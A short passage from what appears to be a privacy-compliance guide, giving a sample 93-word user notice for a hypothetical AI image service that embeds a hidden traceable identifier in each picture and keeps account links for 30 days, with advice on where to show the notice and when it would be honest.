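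### A sample notice

The following 93 words would suit a hypothetical image service that puts a request identifier in every picture and keeps a log for 30 days:

> Each picture you make here contains a hidden number, but not your name or prompt. You can't turn it off, and it can survive screenshots and editing. Our records link the number to your account for 30 days, or longer if a court orders us to keep them. Anyone can use our checker to see that our AI was involved, but only our abuse team can look up your account. We give your details to police or courts only when the law requires it, and we tell you first unless the law forbids it.

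The service would show this notice beside the box where people type their first prompt, with a link to the rest of the information Article 13 requires. When someone saved a picture, a single line could remind them that it contains a number linked to their account. The service could honestly give this notice only if it had checked that no backup or other log could reconnect the number to the account after 30 days.
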